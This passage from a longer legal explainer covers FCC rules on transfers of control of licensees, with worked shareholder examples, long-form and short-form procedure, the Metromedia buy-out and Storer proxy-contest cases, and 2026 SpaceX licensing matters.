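An investor can also gain control through several terms that look harmless separately. The FCC staff restated the agency's position that a deal between a smaller licensee and a large investor transfers control if its terms together are "designed financially to force" the licensee into a sale or a major refinancing. The FCC's examples were management contracts combined with loans, rights of first refusal (the right to match another buyer's offer) and puts (the right to make someone else buy one's shares).

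Suppose Ms Adams's small company borrows $20 million from Mr Brown's large one. He manages the network and has a right of first refusal and a put, which lets him make her buy his shares after five years. He does so as soon as he can, and she owes him the price of the shares on top of the loan. If she cannot pay, she has to sell. Other bidders may not want to spend money on an offer that Mr Brown can match, so he is the likely buyer. She makes every decision about the sale herself, but the agreements she signed at the start limited her choices.

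In 2000 the FCC adopted a simpler rule on managers for deciding which companies qualify for small-business benefits. Under this rule, a manager has a controlling interest if it can determine, or "significantly influence", the services a licensee offers, the terms on which it offers them or the prices it charges. A company can check a draft contract against that list more easily than it can predict how the FCC would judge all the circumstances. However, the rule could also cover many managers with no veto and no shares, since most outside managers probably have some influence over prices.

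### Crossing 50 percent

The FCC's wireless rule treats any rise in ownership from below 50 percent to 50 percent or more as a transfer of control. The FCC extended that rule to companies authorised to provide international telecommunications services when it rewrote section 63.24 of its rules in its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002).

Verizon objected that an owner who already controls a company does not always gain control by buying more of it. The FCC agreed that such a change could be pro forma, but wanted to know about it because the type of control had changed from de facto to de jure. A company could make a pro forma change first and notify the FCC by letter within 30 days. The letter had to certify that this change and all earlier pro forma changes together had not put a different party in actual control. This kept an owner from handing over a company in small steps and calling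 each one pro forma. If the FCC later decided that a change treated as pro forma was substantial, it could rescind its approval.

The 2002 order dealt only with owners who rise to 50 percent, but the FCC's rule for broadcasters, in a 2015 reprint, also covers owners who lose control. Under that rule, a transfer occurs when a person, or a group acting together, "gains or loses affirmative or negative (50%) control", and the parties need the FCC's consent beforehand. On that wording, a broadcaster's half-owner who buys one more share needs consent, because she goes from negative to affirmative control. Whether she must use the long or the short form depends on whether the change is substantial.

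The difference between the two rules matters if Ms Adams and Mr Brown own half each and she sells 1 percent to Ms Carter. Ms Adams can no longer block a resolution alone, because Mr Brown and Ms Carter can pass one with 51 percent. Mr Brown can still block any resolution with his 50 percent. The broadcast rule requires consent because Ms Adams has lost negative control. No one has risen to 50 percent or gained a majority, so the 2002 crossing rule would not apply, and the FCC would have to ask whether actual control had changed. For holdings below 50 percent in mobile licences, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) directs the FCC to consider how ownership is distributed, so one large holder among many small ones may be treated differently from one of three equals.

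Holding half the votes does not count as control under every FCC rule. Under foreign-ownership rules published in the Federal Register and effective from 11 May 2026, the FCC can treat a limited partner as holding far more votes than its real stake, in some cases 100 percent. It uses this "deemed" interest to measure potential influence and to decide which foreign investors need specific approval. The FCC says that a deemed interest of 50 percent or more is not in itself a finding of control. A foreign investor in that position can ask for advance approval to increase its holding to 49.99 percent, as long as it does not gain actual control.

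### One company at three splits

Suppose a broadcaster has 100 voting shares and an ordinary resolution needs 51 votes. Ms Adams and Mr Brown start with 50 each. He sells her one share, and later she sells him two.

| Votes (Adams / Brown) | Who can pass an ordinary resolution | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | Neither alone | Either |
| 51 / 49 | Adams | Adams |
| 49 / 51, with vetoes for Adams | Brown, except where she has a veto | Brown, and Adams where she has a veto |

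When Mr Brown and Ms Adams each own 50 percent of a company, both have negative control. If he sells her one share, amounting to 1 percent of the company, she gains affirmative control and he loses his power to block. The broadcast rule requires consent for this sale because she can now outvote him on every ordinary resolution. If the company were an international carrier, the 2002 crossing rule would not cover the sale, since Ms Adams already had 50 percent. The FCC would then need to know who had actually been running the company. If Mr Brown had managed it and she could now dismiss him, there would be a strong case that control had changed.

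When she sells Mr Brown two shares, he rises from 49 to 51 percent and both rules treat the sale as a transfer. How much control he receives depends on her vetoes. Suppose selling the company, issuing shares or dissolving it requires a two-thirds vote. She can block all of these with her 49 votes, since 34 would be enough, but Mr Brown can choose the directors, who set the budget and hire the managers. He therefore controls the company, and her vetoes protect her investment.

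Suppose instead that Mr Brown can still elect the directors, but the company needs her consent for its annual budget, its senior appointments and every contract above $50,000. On the decisions that matter most from day to day, she has nearly as much blocking power as she had with 50 shares. If she also runs the station under a ten-year contract, the FCC may conclude that she never gave up control, and that his 51 percent gives him as little control as SJI's gave it in La Star.

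They could deal with the problem much as NewComm did, by letting the board decide the budget and appointments on its own and raising the limit on contracts. With a limit of $5 million, Ms Adams could stop a reckless purchase but would have no say in who is hired to read the news.

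## Long form or short form: which changes are substantial

When Ms Adams sells Mr Brown the shares that take him from 49 to 51 percent, they need the FCC's consent. Whether the change is "substantial" determines how long they wait for consent and what an opponent can do in the meantime. Congress set out the procedure in section 309 of the Communications Act but did not define "substantial".

### Public notice, a wait and petitions to deny

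Section 309(b) requires the public notice and 30-day wait for applications involving broadcast stations, common carriers such as phone companies, and certain other services. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the wait also applies after notice of any substantial amendment, so parties who renegotiate a deal after filing may have to start the 30 days again.

During the 30-day wait, any "party in interest" may file a petition to deny under section 309(d), and the applicant may reply. The D.C. Circuit's *Storer Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1985) describes the FCC's two options. If there is no substantial and material question of fact, and the FCC finds that a grant would serve the public interest, it grants the application, denies the petition and briefly states its reasons. Otherwise, the application goes to a hearing. A petition therefore does not block a deal by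 itself, but the FCC may need much longer than 30 days to consider it.

Under section 309(c)(2)(B), the wait and the petitions do not apply to involuntary transfers, such as those that follow an owner's death, or to transfers that do not involve "a substantial change in ownership or control". The same subsection exempts minor amendments to applications and minor changes to a station's facilities, so Congress treated these transfers as routine.

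A House committee explained in its 1960 report on the bill that the exceptions dealt with matters "of minor concern", for which a 30-day wait and a petition to deny "would serve no useful purpose". If the FCC made a mistake, an objector could still ask it to reconsider under section 405 of the Act.

The committees that wrote the 1960 procedure had two aims that can conflict. They wanted to give objectors an "orderly and logical" way to oppose an application and a fair chance to appeal, as Judge Wald noted in her dissent in *California Association of the Physically Handicapped, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1985). They also wanted to stop people from using the FCC's procedures to cause delay, the aim the court stressed in the Storer case. The exception for insubstantial changes serves both aims as long as the FCC classifies applications correctly. If the FCC wrongly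 treats a change as insubstantial, objectors lose the rights Congress gave them in 1960.

Section 309(g) lets the FCC sort applications into reasonable classes, and the House committee expected it to do so either by rule or case by case. In its 1998 order on wireless carriers, the FCC said a change is generally substantial if 50 percent or more of a licensee's stock changes hands, or if a shareholder whose qualifications the FCC has never examined reaches 50 percent of the votes. It added that this is not a fixed test, because other facts can show that actual control has moved. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view when it let the FCC use a modified short form for the proxy contest at Storer. The court called a change in ownership or voting rights a major factor, but left open the possibility of a substantial change without one.

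### What the parties file and what opponents can do

Broadcasters now file both forms online as schedules of a single Form 2100, though the forms keep their old numbers. The two differ less in paperwork than their names suggest. The FCC estimates that the long form takes 2 to 7 hours to complete (*Instructions*, 2020) and the short form 1.5 to 4.5 hours (*Application for Consent to Assignment of Broadcast Station Construction Permit or License*, 2020).

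On the short form, the parties first certify that their change fits one of the permitted cases, or attach an explanation of why they are using the form anyway. They then supply:

- the complete, unredacted contract, with a certification that it contains their whole understanding (for an involuntary transfer, the court order takes its place);
- the name, address and citizenship of everyone who gains an attributable interest or gives up any part of one, with their share of the votes, and of the equity and debt, before and after the change;
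- any unresolved questions about the character of the people involved, and any relevant findings against them by courts or agencies.

An attributable interest is a stake or position that gives enough influence to count under the FCC's ownership limits. In a corporation, officers, directors and anyone with at least 5 percent of the votes normally have one. An investor or lender with no votes can also have one if they have provided more than 33 percent of the company's total assets and either have an attributable interest in another media outlet in the same market or supply more than 15 percent of the station's weekly programming.

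The FCC therefore learns a good deal about who is involved even in a pro forma change. The agency already has most of what the short form omits. In the Storer case, this included the company's finances, contracts and network affiliations.

The long form has a separate section on the parties to the application, and it includes further questions about licences that came with special conditions. For example, the FCC awards some noncommercial stations on a points system. The holder must normally run such a station for four years before transferring it. To sell sooner, it must show that the buyer would have scored at least as many points as the original winner, and that the price does not exceed what the seller legitimately spent on applying for and building the station. A similar four-year rule applies to licences awarded under the FCC's priority for Native American tribes.

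The larger differences come after filing.

| Step | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Local notice | A commercial station posts a notice online for 30 days and makes six announcements on air over four weeks | None, but the application goes into the station's online public file |
| Objections before a grant | Petition to deny, which can lead to a hearing | Informal objection |
| Earliest grant | 30 days after the FCC's public notice | No minimum wait |
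| Remedies after a grant | Petition for reconsideration; revocation of the licence in a serious case | The same |

An opponent of a short-form application may first hear of it when the FCC announces the grant. She can then ask for reconsideration, but by then the new arrangement may be in place, and she has lost her chance to demand a hearing beforehand.

Going to court may not help someone who objects to the FCC's use of the short form. A California group representing people with disabilities opposed a transfer of Metromedia shares and wanted the FCC to use the long form. It complained that the broadcaster had neglected captions for viewers with hearing loss and made too little effort to hire disabled people. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the group's appeal because the same man had run the company before and after the transfer, so the transfer had not caused the harm. The group could raise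 its complaint when Metromedia's licences came up for renewal. Judge Wald disagreed, arguing that losing the right to file a petition to deny and ask for a hearing was itself an injury that a court could easily repair.

The majority's reasoning makes many short-form grants hard to challenge in court. The FCC treats a change as insubstantial because the same person stays in control, and that same fact makes it hard for an opponent to show that the change harmed her. She has a stronger argument if she claims that control has passed to someone new.

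### The six cases in the broadcast rule

Section 73.3540(f) of the FCC's rules lists six voluntary changes for which broadcasters may use the short form. The list below follows the text that FindLaw gave as current in January 2025. All the examples except the fifth are invented.

1. *Owners give the licence to a corporation that they own in the same proportions.* Ms Adams and Mr Brown run a station as partners, with 60 and 40 percent. They form a company, take 60 and 40 of its 100 shares, and transfer the licence to it.
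2. *A corporation gives the licence to its shareholders in the same proportions.* The company dissolves, and Ms Adams and Mr Brown go back to holding the licence as partners, 60 to 40.
3. *Shareholders retire, and the interest they transfer is not a controlling one.* Ms Adams has 50 percent of the votes, Mr Brown 30 and Ms Carter 20. Ms Carter retires and sells 10 to each of them, which leaves Ms Adams with 60 and Mr Brown with 40. Ms Adams now has a majority, so the parties need consent, but neither buyer has received a controlling block.
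4. *A company reorganises without substantially changing its beneficial ownership, meaning who ultimately owns it.* Ms Adams and Mr Brown own two broadcasting companies, each 60 to 40, and merge them into one with the same split.
5. *The licence moves between a company and its wholly owned subsidiary, or to another company that the same shareholders own or control.* ClearComm's transfer of its Puerto Rico licences to NewComm was a change of this kind.
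6. *A partner transfers less than a controlling interest in a partnership.* A partner with 20 percent and no role in management sells his interest to a newcomer. A general partner who has 30 percent but runs the business could not rely on this case, because his interest carries control.

In most of these cases the same people own the station in the same proportions, and only the legal form changes. When a new person comes in, as in the sale of the 20 percent partnership interest, someone the FCC has already examined stays in charge.

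A change can match the list on paper and still be substantial in fact, so the FCC staff examined TLD's contracts with NewComm. The 1998 order lets the parties decide which form to use, but the FCC kept the power to reclassify a transaction if they choose wrongly.

The instructions for the short form also allow it for involuntary transfers of control. If an owner dies or becomes incapable, her controlling interest can pass to an executor or another person appointed by a court. If the company goes into bankruptcy or receivership, control can pass to the trustee or receiver. These people hold control only until the court proceedings end. When the executor passes the station to the owner's daughter, or the trustee sells it, the parties must use the long form, because the person who will run the station has not yet been reviewed. The instructions also allow the short form for any voluntary transfer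 of control over a low-power FM station, a type of small noncommercial radio station.

### The limit of half the votes

The instructions generally prohibit the short form when the people the FCC previously approved will keep 50 percent or less of the votes. They also generally prohibit it when more than 50 percent of the votes change hands, even if the buyers are already shareholders.

Suppose Ms Adams owns all 100 votes and sells 50 to Mr Brown, whom the FCC has never examined. Only half the votes have moved, so the sale does not break the second limit. But she keeps only 50 percent, not *more than* 50 percent, so the parties must use the long form.

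The limit on sales between existing shareholders seems justified, even though the FCC already knows who they are. An investor who passed review with 10 percent was presumably harmless as long as someone else made the decisions. If he buys another 60 percent, the public has never had a chance to comment on whether he should run the station himself.

The instructions and the 1998 rule of thumb can lead to different results in borderline cases. If exactly half the votes pass between shareholders the FCC has already approved, the change is substantial under the rule of thumb, but the instructions do not prohibit the short form. The FCC reserves the right to require the long form in any individual case. It has also allowed the short form where the long form would normally apply, as when it let John Kluge, who already ran Metromedia, acquire more than half of its stock.

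### Telephone and mobile carriers report afterwards

Until 1998, wireless carriers also had to get approval before a pro forma change. According to *Public Mobile Radio Services, Personal Communications Services, Wireless Communications Services* (1998), the Federal Register version of that year's order, FCC staff tried to process these applications within 30 days but could not promise a date. A carrier that wanted to merge its local subsidiaries into a regional company therefore had to file well in advance, even though its ultimate owners would stay the same.

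In February 1997 a committee of the Federal Communications Bar Association, a lawyers' group, asked the FCC to stop requiring this. Under section 10 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, the FCC must stop applying a requirement to telecommunications carriers if three conditions hold:

- it is not needed to keep the carriers' charges and practices reasonable and free of unjust discrimination;
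- it is not needed to protect consumers;
- dropping it is consistent with the public interest.

Nobody opposed the request. The FCC concluded that a pro forma change was unlikely to affect prices or service because the same party stayed in control. The only purpose of reviewing such applications in advance was to check that they were pro forma, and the FCC was handling hundreds of routine ones a year, mostly to update its records. It decided that a notice after the change would be enough.

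Under the order, a wireless carrier can complete a pro forma change before notifying the FCC, but must do so within 30 days of the change. It can use the usual application form or a letter that lists every affected licence. A letter must contain the same kind of certification about cumulative changes that the FCC later required from international carriers. The carrier must also update its ownership report. The FCC then lists the change publicly as granted, and anyone with an interest has 30 days from that notice to ask for reconsideration.

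The order covers the same six cases as the broadcast rule, with four main exceptions:

- *Licences with financial strings attached.* Some carriers won licences in blocks reserved for smaller companies, received a discount at auction, or paid the government in instalments. Even a transfer between related companies could affect their eligibility or the government's chance of getting its money, so they still need approval first. In 1998 the FCC took at least 90 days over these applications, partly because it had to coordinate the loan documents with the Treasury.
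- *Proxy contests.* The FCC wanted to check in advance that a fight over the board would not hand control to people it had never examined.
- *Licensees that are not telecommunications carriers.* Section 10 does not cover organisations that use radio only for their own purposes, such as police forces and private companies with their own microwave links.
- *Broadcasters.* The FCC explained that different statutory and policy considerations apply to them.

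Because of the exception for private users, a railroad needs permission before it moves the licence for its switching radios into a subsidiary, even though a national mobile carrier can move thousands of licences this way and report it later. The FCC acknowledged the inconvenience to companies that hold both kinds of licence and said it would consider a faster procedure for private licences.

With this order, the FCC also accepts the risk that a carrier will wrongly classify its change as pro forma, in which case the FCC would find out only after a new person had taken control. The FCC described such mistakes as rare, but the published version of the order gives no count. The FCC's safeguard is its power to rescind approval, which could mean undoing a deal that has already closed.

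### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The statutory exception for insubstantial changes was still in force in February 2026, and it referred to the consent provision by its old number, section 310(b).

Satellite licensing has changed most. On 22 July 2026 the FCC adopted the order in *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), which replaces the satellite rules in part 25 of its regulations with a new part 100. Part 25 contained the older rule on changes in "the party controlling the affairs of the licensee". The FCC described the new process as a "licensing assembly line", in which companies file applications in standard modules so that staff can process them faster. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the earlier proposal would have kept Schedule A, the existing form for assignments and transfers of control, as one of these modules.

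The FCC can change the forms and timetable for satellite companies on its own, but the consent requirement comes from section 310(d). To drop it, even for satellite operators that are telecommunications carriers, the FCC would have to show that the three conditions in section 10 are met. DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026) notes that the FCC also asked for comments on further changes to part 100. A satellite company that plans a sale in late 2026 should therefore check which rules are in force on the day it files.

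Because of the repeal of the national television cap in August 2026, opponents of a large purchase can no longer rely on the cap in a petition to deny a long-form application. The repeal does not affect whether a change is substantial.

### Four changes and the form each needs

Suppose a broadcaster has 100 votes, nobody has special vetoes, and no outside manager runs the station. The FCC approved Ms Adams as an owner when it granted the licence.

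Suppose a woman owns all 100 votes in a company that holds a licence, and she sells 30 of them to Mr Brown. She still has 70, and he can neither pass nor block an ordinary resolution. Nobody has gained or lost control, so the parties do not need to file either the long form or the short form.

**She and Mr Brown, whom the FCC has also approved, each have 50 of the 100 votes, and he sells her one.** The broadcast rule requires consent for this sale, but they can probably use the short form because only 1 percent of the votes has moved and both owners have already passed a review. If the sale also ended Mr Brown's actual control of the station, the FCC could ask for the long form.

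Suppose one approved shareholder has 80 of a licence holder's 100 votes and another, Mr Brown, has 20. If she sells him 55, he will have 75 and she will have 25. Approved owners will still hold every vote, but the parties must use the long form because more than half the votes will have changed hands.

For example, the sole owner of a licence holder has 100 votes and sells 45 to Mr Brown one year and 10 to Ms Carter the next. The first sale leaves her with 55 and needs no application. The second moves only 10 percent of the votes, but it leaves her and Mr Brown with 45 each and Ms Carter with 10, so nobody has a majority. The FCC has examined neither buyer, and the only owner it approved now holds less than half the votes, so the second sale needs the long form even though no buyer has gained control.

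If the company were a mobile carrier, the sale of one vote between equal owners would need at most a notice within 30 days, provided that actual control did not change. The sale of 55 votes would need approval in advance. The sale to Ms Carter would probably need it too, because the carrier could not truthfully certify that the two sales together had left ultimate control unchanged.

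## Insiders who turn working control into majority ownership

A chief executive with a quarter of the shares can run a broadcaster for years if the other owners are too scattered to organise against him. If he then buys most of them out, more than half the votes change hands, but he stays in charge. The general limit on Form 316, the short form, suggests that he should file the long form, because the limit applies even when the buyer is already a shareholder. In 1984 the FCC nevertheless accepted the short form for such a purchase at Metromedia, whose stations included KTTV in Los Angeles.

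### The Metromedia buy-out

John Kluge, Metromedia's chairman, president and chief executive, owned 26 percent of its stock. He proposed to buy more than half of the company's stock from public shareholders, none of whom had as much as 5 percent, which would raise his stake to more than three-quarters. The purchase was a leveraged buy-out, paid for largely with borrowed money. The deal was worth $1.5 billion, and only part of it concerned broadcasting.

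Metromedia applied on the short form, although its submissions ran to more than 600 pages. The California Association of the Physically Handicapped, which had complained about captions and hiring, objected. Sue Gottfried joined the objection on behalf of deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers in KTTV's area. They had already opposed the renewal of KTTV's licence, and they asked the FCC to delay the transfer until it had dealt with that complaint.

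The FCC granted the applications in an order released on 10 April 1984, and later refused to reconsider. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Commission held that Kluge's move from de facto to de jure control was not a substantial change in ownership or control. Undisputed evidence showed that he had controlled Metromedia for many years with the FCC's approval. The FCC's index entry for the case, *Applications of Metromedia to transfer corporate control*, describes a transfer "from John Kluge (De Facto) to John Kluge (De Jure)".

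The Commission also told the objectors that the transfer would not alter Metromedia's policies or practices, and that they could still oppose the renewal of any station's licence. It saw no reason to depart from its usual practice of considering complaints about one station when that station's licence came up for renewal.

### Why earlier approval matters

Kluge's case depended on the FCC having already accepted him as the person in control. An insider who has never told the FCC about his working control would take a risk by making the same argument, because saying that he has run the company for years may amount to admitting an unapproved transfer. If he denies having had control, his purchase puts a new person in control and needs the long form.

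A founder can meet this condition more easily. Suppose the FCC approves Ms Adams when she owns all of a broadcaster, and she later sells shares to the public until she has 26 percent. She needs consent when her share falls to 50 percent or less, and she must normally apply through the full procedure because of the limits on the short form. If the FCC recognises then that she will still run the company, she has the approved working control that Kluge had, and she can cite Metromedia when she wants to buy the shares back.

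### Dismissed for lack of standing

The Association appealed, and the court ruled in December 1985. Federal courts hear a challenge only from someone with standing, which requires an injury, a link between that injury and the challenged conduct, and a likelihood that the court can remedy it. Judge Ginsburg, writing for herself and Judge Bork, found no such link, because Kluge would have run the stations even if the FCC had refused consent.

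The judges contrasted this with a licence renewal, without which a station cannot keep broadcasting, and with sales that bring in a new operator. In an earlier case over the radio station WEFM, the buyer had planned to replace classical music with contemporary music, so listeners could trace their loss to the sale.

The Association had by then challenged a licence renewal, without success. FCC staff rejected its complaints about KTTV in March 1985, and the commissioners declined to review that decision in September. The Association could still challenge the renewal in court, so the judges were right that another remedy existed. But a renewal concerns one station, and a petitioner cannot use it to contest whether a single shareholder should gain a permanent majority in the parent company.

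The majority said that the Association's difficulty was not with its arguments about the short form, so the court never decided whether the FCC had classified the buy-out correctly. Metromedia remains an FCC precedent, but in this appeal the court did not approve the FCC's reasoning.

### Judge Wald's reply

Judge Wald disagreed that the transfer changed nothing for viewers. She wrote that by letting Metromedia's management increase its share of the votes by more than 50 percentage points, the FCC was "nullifying any possibility of other shareholders acting to remedy the harm". Until the buy-out, but not after it, the public shareholders could, at least in principle, have made Kluge behave differently or replaced him.

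Wald's colleagues thought it "implausible in the extreme" that scattered shareholders would rise up against Kluge to help disabled viewers. She answered that shareholders often put resolutions on social questions to annual meetings, and that several small holders could pool their votes and elect some directors. She pointed to the committee whose members challenged Storer's board while holding only 5.3 percent of the stock between them.

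The majority was more persuasive about captions, because shareholders who organise a campaign usually want a higher share price, and captions cost the company money. Wald's point is stronger as a general argument about control. If Kluge had run the stations badly enough to damage the business, shareholders would have had a reason to act, and that prospect might have restrained him.

She also argued that the FCC could have changed Metromedia's conduct by refusing consent or attaching conditions to it. According to the Association's brief, captioning significantly more programmes would have added an average of about $2,200 an hour to costs. That was a small price for completing a $1.5 billion deal. The majority replied that this was the kind of speculation the Supreme Court had rejected in cases about tax exemptions for hospitals and private schools.

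Wald was probably right that Metromedia would have paid for captions to save the deal. But the same pressure would let an opponent delay a large transaction until the company settled a largely unrelated complaint.

### What a majority adds to 26 percent

Suppose Ms Adams runs a broadcaster with 100 voting shares. She has 26, no other shareholder has 5 or more, and a resolution passes with a majority of the votes cast. Small shareholders often do not vote, and when they don't, her 26 shares make up more than 26% of the votes cast.

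| Votes cast, including hers | Votes needed to win | Extra votes she needs | Votes her opponents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31 | 5 | 31 of the other 34 |
| 80 | 41 | 15 | 41 of the other 54 |
| 100 | 51 | 25 | 51 of the other 74 |

If only 60 votes are cast, her opponents would have to win over nearly everybody else who votes. Even if every shareholder voted, at least 11 of them would have to vote together against her, since ten holders with fewer than 5 votes each cannot reach 51. For ordinary purposes she is in control, and the FCC is right to treat her as the person who decides what the station does.

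Her position still depends on other people's consent or indifference. If she loses enough money, a rival bidder could offer the public shareholders a good price and outvote her with their shares. If she buys 51 of those shares herself, she has 77 and the others have 23. Nobody can then remove her or take over the company without her agreement. She can replace any director who objects to her plans, and she can sell control to one buyer as a single block.

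The FCC's defence is that the licence concerns her relations with the public, and these gains affect only her relations with other shareholders. Viewers get the same programmes from the same person. The FCC can still revoke a licence or refuse to renew it, however much of the company she owns, and it never relied on shareholders to police captions or news.

That defence is convincing the day after the purchase, but weaker ten years later. The FCC approved Ms Adams as a manager whom a majority of the shareholders could dismiss. Once she owns 77 percent, a bad decision that would once have led to her dismissal may have no consequence until the next renewal. The FCC has examined her character and experience, but when it approved her working control, it did not have to consider whether she should run the station if nobody could remove her.

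A leveraged buy-out raises a separate problem because it changes the company's finances. A licensee that must pay interest on large new debts has less money for news and local programming. The short form relies on what the agency already knows about the company's finances, and the buy-out makes that knowledge out of date. Metromedia's 600 pages may have covered the loans, but opponents who doubted the financing could not demand a hearing.

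### Ownership or control

The Association claimed that Kluge's purchase substantially changed the ownership of Metromedia, but did not claim that it changed who controlled the company. Under the statute, a substantial change in either ownership or control requires the full procedure.

Wald accepted this argument in a footnote. If the court had reached the merits, she would have held that the FCC was wrong, even though control had not substantially changed. She wrote that, under the Commission's own precedents, a transfer of more than half of a company's voting stock was a substantial change in ownership. She was less sure of the remedy, because the FCC had already considered the group's complaints as informal objections and sending the case back might have achieved little.

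Wald's reading of the statute's wording is hard to rebut. If "ownership" meant only ownership that brings control to a new person, Congress would not have needed the word. The FCC's result fits the exception's purpose better than its text, since a long review of a man the FCC already knew could look pointless. But a $1.5 billion purchase of most of a company is difficult to describe as a minor change.

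The FCC's own reasoning in later cases soon made the Metromedia result even harder to defend. In the Storer case it stressed that a majority of shareholders would keep ultimate legal control of the company, including the right to vote out the board. In the next dispute, over another broadcaster, Multimedia, a bidder wanted a trustee to buy a majority of the shares immediately and hold them while the FCC considered the bidder's long-form application. The Commission agreed, partly because it found that restrictions on the trustee made the change insubstantial.

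*Dissenting statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* (1985) objected that Multimedia's shareholders would lose the same voting rights that the Commission had just treated as crucial at Storer. Quello considered Metromedia different because the FCC had relied there on a detailed showing that the buyer already had working control. At Multimedia, some parties said the board had working control, but the Commission made no such finding, and it had rejected a similar theory about Storer's board.

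By the Storer test, Metromedia's public shareholders also lost something important, because they held a majority between them and the buy-out took away their right to vote out the board. The two decisions are consistent only if one person's proven, approved control counts for more than the power of scattered shareholders to end it. On Quello's account, a board or a team of executives cannot assume that its day-to-day authority is equivalent to that kind of control. Five managers who jointly buy out the public would therefore have a weaker claim to the short form than Kluge had, even if they had run the company together for years.

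### How the exception fits the limit on moving votes

The FCC's (2016) instructions for Form 316 "generally" bar its use when a transaction moves more than half the votes. Two sentences later, they refer applicants to Metromedia for guidance on which transactions qualify. Kluge's purchase would exceed the limit, but the word "generally" leaves room for cases like his.

The two are consistent if the limit is meant for shareholders who left the decisions to others, since Kluge had been making the decisions. A lawyer relying on Metromedia should therefore prove what the buyer has done at the company, with the kind of evidence the FCC uses in disputes over de facto control.

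The instructions do not specify how much proof is enough, how long the buyer must have been in charge, or how large a stake the buyer must already have. A founder with 45 percent who chooses most of the directors has a good case, but one with 8 percent and a strong reputation has a poor case because the next board could dismiss her.

The FCC accepted similar reasoning outside broadcasting in its 2002 order on international carriers. The order treats an owner's move past 50 percent as a pro forma change if the owner already controls the company. A founder with working control of an international telephone company could therefore become its majority owner, as Kluge did, and report the change afterwards.

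### SpaceX: a purchase and a share listing

Elon Musk's SpaceX holds FCC licences for satellites, earth stations, private radio systems and experiments. In 2026 it made two corporate changes that might seem to require the FCC's consent. On 2 February it bought xAI, an artificial intelligence and social media company. On 12 June it raised $75 billion in its initial public offering, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported.

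By October 2026, no application for FCC consent to either change had come to light, on the long form or the short one. Judging by the published voting figures, neither change seems to have transferred control of SpaceX. In October 2025, before the xAI purchase, an objector described Musk as SpaceX's majority shareholder. In May 2026, after the purchase, he had 85.1 percent of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for the listing, stated that he would still be able to control the election of directors after the listing. The new shareholders are like a buyer who takes 30 of Ms Adams's 100 votes.

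If xAI held any FCC licence, SpaceX's purchase would also have transferred control of a licensee to SpaceX, and so to Musk. If he already controlled xAI, the transfer would probably have been pro forma.

xAI's lenders had their own reasons to care about a change of control. SpaceX kept xAI as a separate, wholly owned subsidiary, and Teslarati, retelling a Reuters report, wrote that this structure avoided a clause that could have forced xAI to repay its bondholders immediately. A clause in a loan agreement has the meaning its drafters gave it, and a careful buyer can arrange a deal to fall outside it. Under the FCC's approach, a separate subsidiary would make little difference, because the agency would still ask who ran the company before and after.

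Musk's majority comes from shares with extra votes, so he did not need to buy out the public as Kluge did. Fortune (2026) described a letter in which investors calculated that the planned share structure would give him 79 percent of the votes with 42 percent of the equity, less than the 85.1 percent of votes he held before the listing. Only holders of Class B shares, which he controls, can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director.

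With about 80 percent of all the votes, he hardly needs that protection. It would matter if his share of the total vote fell below half because he sold shares or the company issued new ones. Under the terms in the prospectus, he would still elect a majority of the board for as long as he held most of the Class B votes. The power to choose the board is one of the things the FCC considers when it looks for de facto control, so it might well find that he had never given up control, even though he had lost his majority of the votes. If he later bought enough shares to get back above 50 percent, he could make Kluge's argument.

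### When a controller faces a full review

SpaceX has gone through the FCC's full procedure to buy other companies' licences. In June 2026 its subsidiary Starlink Spectrum Holdings applied to buy a company that held three mobile-frequency licences, covering 62 counties in eight states and about 4 percent of the US population. The FCC's notice (2026) set a deadline of 17 August for petitions to deny and allowed further time for replies. The FCC approved the purchase in October (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *FCC Approves Starlink's Bid To Take Over Tristar Licenses*).

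The transfer of three licences from a small holder to Starlink went through public notice and a formal period for objections. Kluge's purchase of most of the stock in the television group he ran did not, although it involved more money and a larger audience. The FCC treated the two differently because it focuses on who is in control, and Kluge already controlled KTTV, whereas Starlink was new to the three licences.

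Buying spectrum from another company can also reopen questions about the person who controls the buyer. In the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), agency staff approved SpaceX's $17 billion purchase of about 65 megahertz of spectrum from EchoStar, a satellite and wireless company. A group called Frequency Forward had petitioned to deny the deal and asked for a hearing on whether SpaceX was fit to remain a licensee. It argued that loans and business interests in China put Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, under the influence of the Chinese Communist Party.

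The staff found no evidence in the record that the loans gave anyone control over Musk or SpaceX. They also noted that SpaceX had disclosed every holder of 10 percent or more, and that the Commission had previously found the company qualified. The petition failed, but the staff had to answer it in a published decision. Frequency Forward got that answer because SpaceX wanted more licences. If a founder already has the licences she needs and only wants a larger share of her own company, her opponents have no similar chance to get their objections answered until the licences come up for renewal.

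Kluge's advantage does not extend to a founder's family. If Ms Adams, a founder with 77 votes, gives 55 of them to her daughter, more than half the votes change hands and Ms Adams keeps only 22. Even if the daughter has managed the station for a decade, her mother had the majority throughout and could overrule or dismiss her. Unless the FCC has already approved the daughter as the person in control, she needs the long form, and viewers can petition against her before she takes over.

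## New boards and new managers in shareholder-owned companies

Many large companies have no controller like Kluge. Thousands of people and funds each hold a small number of shares, and the directors and executives run the business. When the shareholders of such a company elect a new board, no votes change hands, but different people start deciding what the stations do. In 1985, a contest for the board of Storer Communications raised the question of whether such a change needs the FCC's consent first, which the D.C. Circuit described as a new question.

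### The contest at Storer

On 19 March 1985 a group called the Committee for Full Value of Storer Communications told the FCC that it owned or could vote 5.3 percent of the company's stock and would try to replace the board. Its nominees promised to sell the company's assets and pay the net proceeds to the shareholders. The Committee believed that an election by the existing shareholders didn't need the FCC's consent. It knew that the FCC had handled such plans on the short form before, so it enclosed a completed one in case the agency wanted it.

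A week later Storer asked the FCC to dismiss the application. It argued that the existing board controlled the company, so a new board would be taking de facto control and needed approval on the long form. That reading favoured the incumbents, because the shareholders were due to meet on 7 May and a petition to deny could easily have delayed the FCC's decision past that date.

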